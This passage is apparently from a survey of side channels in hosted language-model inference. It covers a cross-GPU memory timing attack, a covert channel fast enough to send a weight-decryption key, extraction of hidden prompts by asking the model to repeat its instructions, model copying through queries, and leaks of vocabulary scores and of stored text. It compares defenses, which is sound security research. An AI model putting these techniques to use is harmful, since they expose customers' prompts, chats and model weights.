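Cloud companies often rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory, but they all share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a program on one GPU repeatedly reads its own data from main memory and times each read. When another customer's GPU writes to many different pages, the reads take longer, by about 80 nanoseconds in a controlled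 test.

Address translation probably causes the slowdown. For each new page, the hardware between the GPU and memory must look up the page's location in tables that are also in main memory. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers turned translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

A model too large for its GPU may write to main memory throughout generation, so the length of the resulting slowdown reveals the length of the answer. In tests where the researchers set the answer lengths, the attack's estimates had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true lengths on five models when it separated the requests correctly. When the model decided where to stop, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. On the three larger models, three of nine runs failed because the program couldn't separate one request from the next. The attack could also detect refusals, but only from models that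 refuse briefly.

The attack needs sustained writes of more than about 2 gigabytes per second, and it can't separate overlapping requests. It detected nothing in four tests of vLLM moving its key-value cache to main memory, where the writes came in short bursts. A busy hospital service would therefore be a difficult target.

The researchers tested boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts, not confidential VMs. Encrypting the data wouldn't change how many pages the GPU writes to. But a confidential GPU sends its data through a staging buffer, and the signal would be weaker if that buffer reuses a small region of memory.

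Two cooperating programs can use the same channel deliberately. One program switched its memory traffic on and off, and the other received 20 bits per second without errors. At that speed, a malicious program could send a 256-bit decryption key for the weights in 13 seconds and a 4,000-token note in about an hour.

Song and colleagues found that the most effective defense was to give customers who don't trust each other different memory controllers, the circuits that connect processors to main memory. This reduced the slowdown from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. The victim can also keep writing to a fixed region of 256 MiB, and the attacker then did no better than guessing. The researchers didn't measure how much either defense reduces throughput.

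### What the answers give away

A hidden prompt influences every answer, and a client can ask the model to repeat its instructions. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can identify hidden prompts with suitable questions. Limiting the number of queries hardly helps, because a 3,000-token prompt fits into six 500-token answers. FlashProve-Next keeps the hidden prompt out of its proofs, but the answers may still reveal it. Providers should therefore not put passwords or customer data in hidden prompts.

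Query limits protect a model's exact weights much better than its behavior. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a 500-token answer carries about a kilobyte. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, as much data as about 130 million such answers. A competitor who only wants a model that behaves similarly needs far fewer answers. VECODI's limit on the number of runs can slow such copying but can't rule it out, and a client with many accounts may get around per-account limits.

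Returning the score of every vocabulary entry leaks more than returning the chosen token. The model computes the scores by multiplying its last vector by a final matrix. Suppose the vocabulary has three entries and the vector has only one. Two requests might return the scores $(2, 4, 10)$ and $(3, 6, 15)$, both multiples of $(1, 2, 5)$. The client learns that the vector has one entry and learns the final matrix up to a constant factor.

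For a model with vectors of 4,096 entries, slightly more than 4,096 sets of scores reveal that width in the same way, apart from rounding. They also reveal the final matrix up to a change of coordinates. Encrypted inference has this leak if the client decrypts all the scores to pick the next token itself. An ordinary provider can avoid it by returning only the token.

A service can also expose other people's text. REST speeds up generation by proposing continuations from a store of existing text, so if several tokens arrive together, that sequence must be in the store. Wei and colleagues asked a model to write text, noted which sequences arrived together, and used them to prompt for more. In three hours, they extracted 200,000 different sequences from a store of 120,000 conversations. If a provider filled such a store with its customers' chats, another client could extract parts of the hospital's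 notes even with perfect isolation. Wei and colleagues recommend using only public data in the store and removing names and addresses.

Papers on the constructions differ in whether they declare these leaks:

| Channel | Constructions it affects | How their papers treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing, including speculative decoding | Ordinary APIs, attested gateways and services on confidential VMs, with or without proofs of correctness. Encrypted inference sends ciphertexts whose size doesn't depend on the words, so only their number and timing remain | Wang and Tian leave it out of scope. Kanpak and Unat declare the lengths and fix the number of output tokens |
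| Shared caches | Any service in which clients share a cache, including inside a confidential VM | Asad and colleagues exclude side channels from the guarantees of confidential VMs |
| Memory accesses | Trusted hardware whose program looks up text in tables on the CPU. Conventional encrypted inference follows a public schedule | *OTRO* hides the tokenizer's lookups. Asad and colleagues and VECODI exclude side channels |
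| Timing from another GPU | Servers where different customers' GPUs share a memory controller and one of them writes steadily to main memory; untested on confidential VMs | Falls under the side channels that Asad and colleagues exclude |
| Answers | All of them | VECODI declares it and leaves the query limit to the model's owner. FlashProve-Next allows whatever the API already returns |
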